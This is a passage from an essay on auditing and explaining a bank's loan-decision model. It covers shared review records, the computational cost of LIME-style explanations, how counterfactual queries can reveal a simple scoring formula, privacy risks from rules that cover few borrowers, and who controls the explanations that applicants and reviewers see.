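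Testing each summary against the model wouldn't reveal the problem, because all three are true. But a reviewer could compare them if each linked to a shared record of the applicant's inputs, the model version, the cut-off, the comparison group and the changes the software tested. The reviewer could then see that the 4 points for dependents came from a comparison with other parents, while the data scientist's figure of 8 came from a comparison with all applicants.

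The record would contain the missing fact only if the software had tested for it. The bank could require the software to vary every input, including those that no applicant can change, and to show the reviewer each single change that would have reversed the decision. For this applicant, any one of three changes would have done so: no dependents, a debt ratio below 27% or an income above $62,000. The applicant's letter might still mention only the debt ratio, which is the most useful as advice, but the reviewer would also see the other two.

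*Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* supports this kind of comparison because it calls for answers that can be traced to the observations and rules behind them. If two answers seem to conflict, people can trace both and find out why. Someone still has to do the tracing, and the bank should make it part of a named person's job.

### What a shared record costs

The first drawback is upkeep. The abalone record stays current only if the network never changes. When the bank retrains its loan model, it can reuse the old applications but has to recalculate every output and explanation. It also has to keep the old record, because people refused loans under the earlier version may still want to dispute the decision.

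The computation needed to explain predictions depends on the model. LIME tested 5,000 altered copies of each snail's data, so explaining all 4,177 snails took about 21 million predictions. That is manageable for a small neural network, but not for a large language model. AlMarri and colleagues used a method that needs less computation, but it still took about 440 calls to the language model for each loan, or 440,000 for 1,000 applicants. A bank with such a model might have to explain only a sample of its decisions, or explain a decision only when someone asks.

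Answering questions can also reveal the model. Anyone who could ask the loan model "what if?" would need only four scores to work out the whole formula:

| Question | Score | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| The refused applicant | 61 | Starting point |
| The same, with a debt ratio of 39% | 62 | Debt counts 1 point per percentage point |
| The same, with an income of $41,000 | 60.5 | Income counts −0.5 per $1,000 |
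| The same, with four dependents | 65 | Each dependent counts 4 |

An opaque model would take many more questions to work out. The bank could limit how many questions people may ask, or return only "approved" or "refused", but either restriction would also make the system less useful to honest applicants. If the bank is willing to publish its formula, as Rudin would recommend, it needs neither restriction.

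The exposure of past customers is harder to accept. Two of the 20 abalone rules covered only one snail each. With loan records, a rule based on one borrower could nearly reveal that person's income, debt ratio and number of dependents, and a colleague or relative might recognise the borrower. Removing names wouldn't prevent this. The bank could hide rules that cover fewer than, say, 20 people from everyone except the reviewer, but applicants with unusual circumstances would then get poorer explanations. If the bank deletes old customers' data, it can no longer show which cases a rule came from.

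Whoever designs the views decides what each person learns. In the example of the three summaries, designers chose to compare the applicant with other parents, and to mention only debt in the letter. Instructions to a language model give designers the same power less visibly. Truss and colleagues told their model to support the idea of people and AI working together, which is harmless, but a bank could just as easily tell a model to emphasise debt and avoid mentioning children.

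*Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* lets each organisation decide who may read or change the record, and acknowledges that some people may get less access than they would like. The bank could reduce the risk by storing the instructions and every explanation it sends, and letting the reviewer open all of them. The reviewer should also decide what goes into their own view, since a product manager who wants to release the model has a reason to leave things out.
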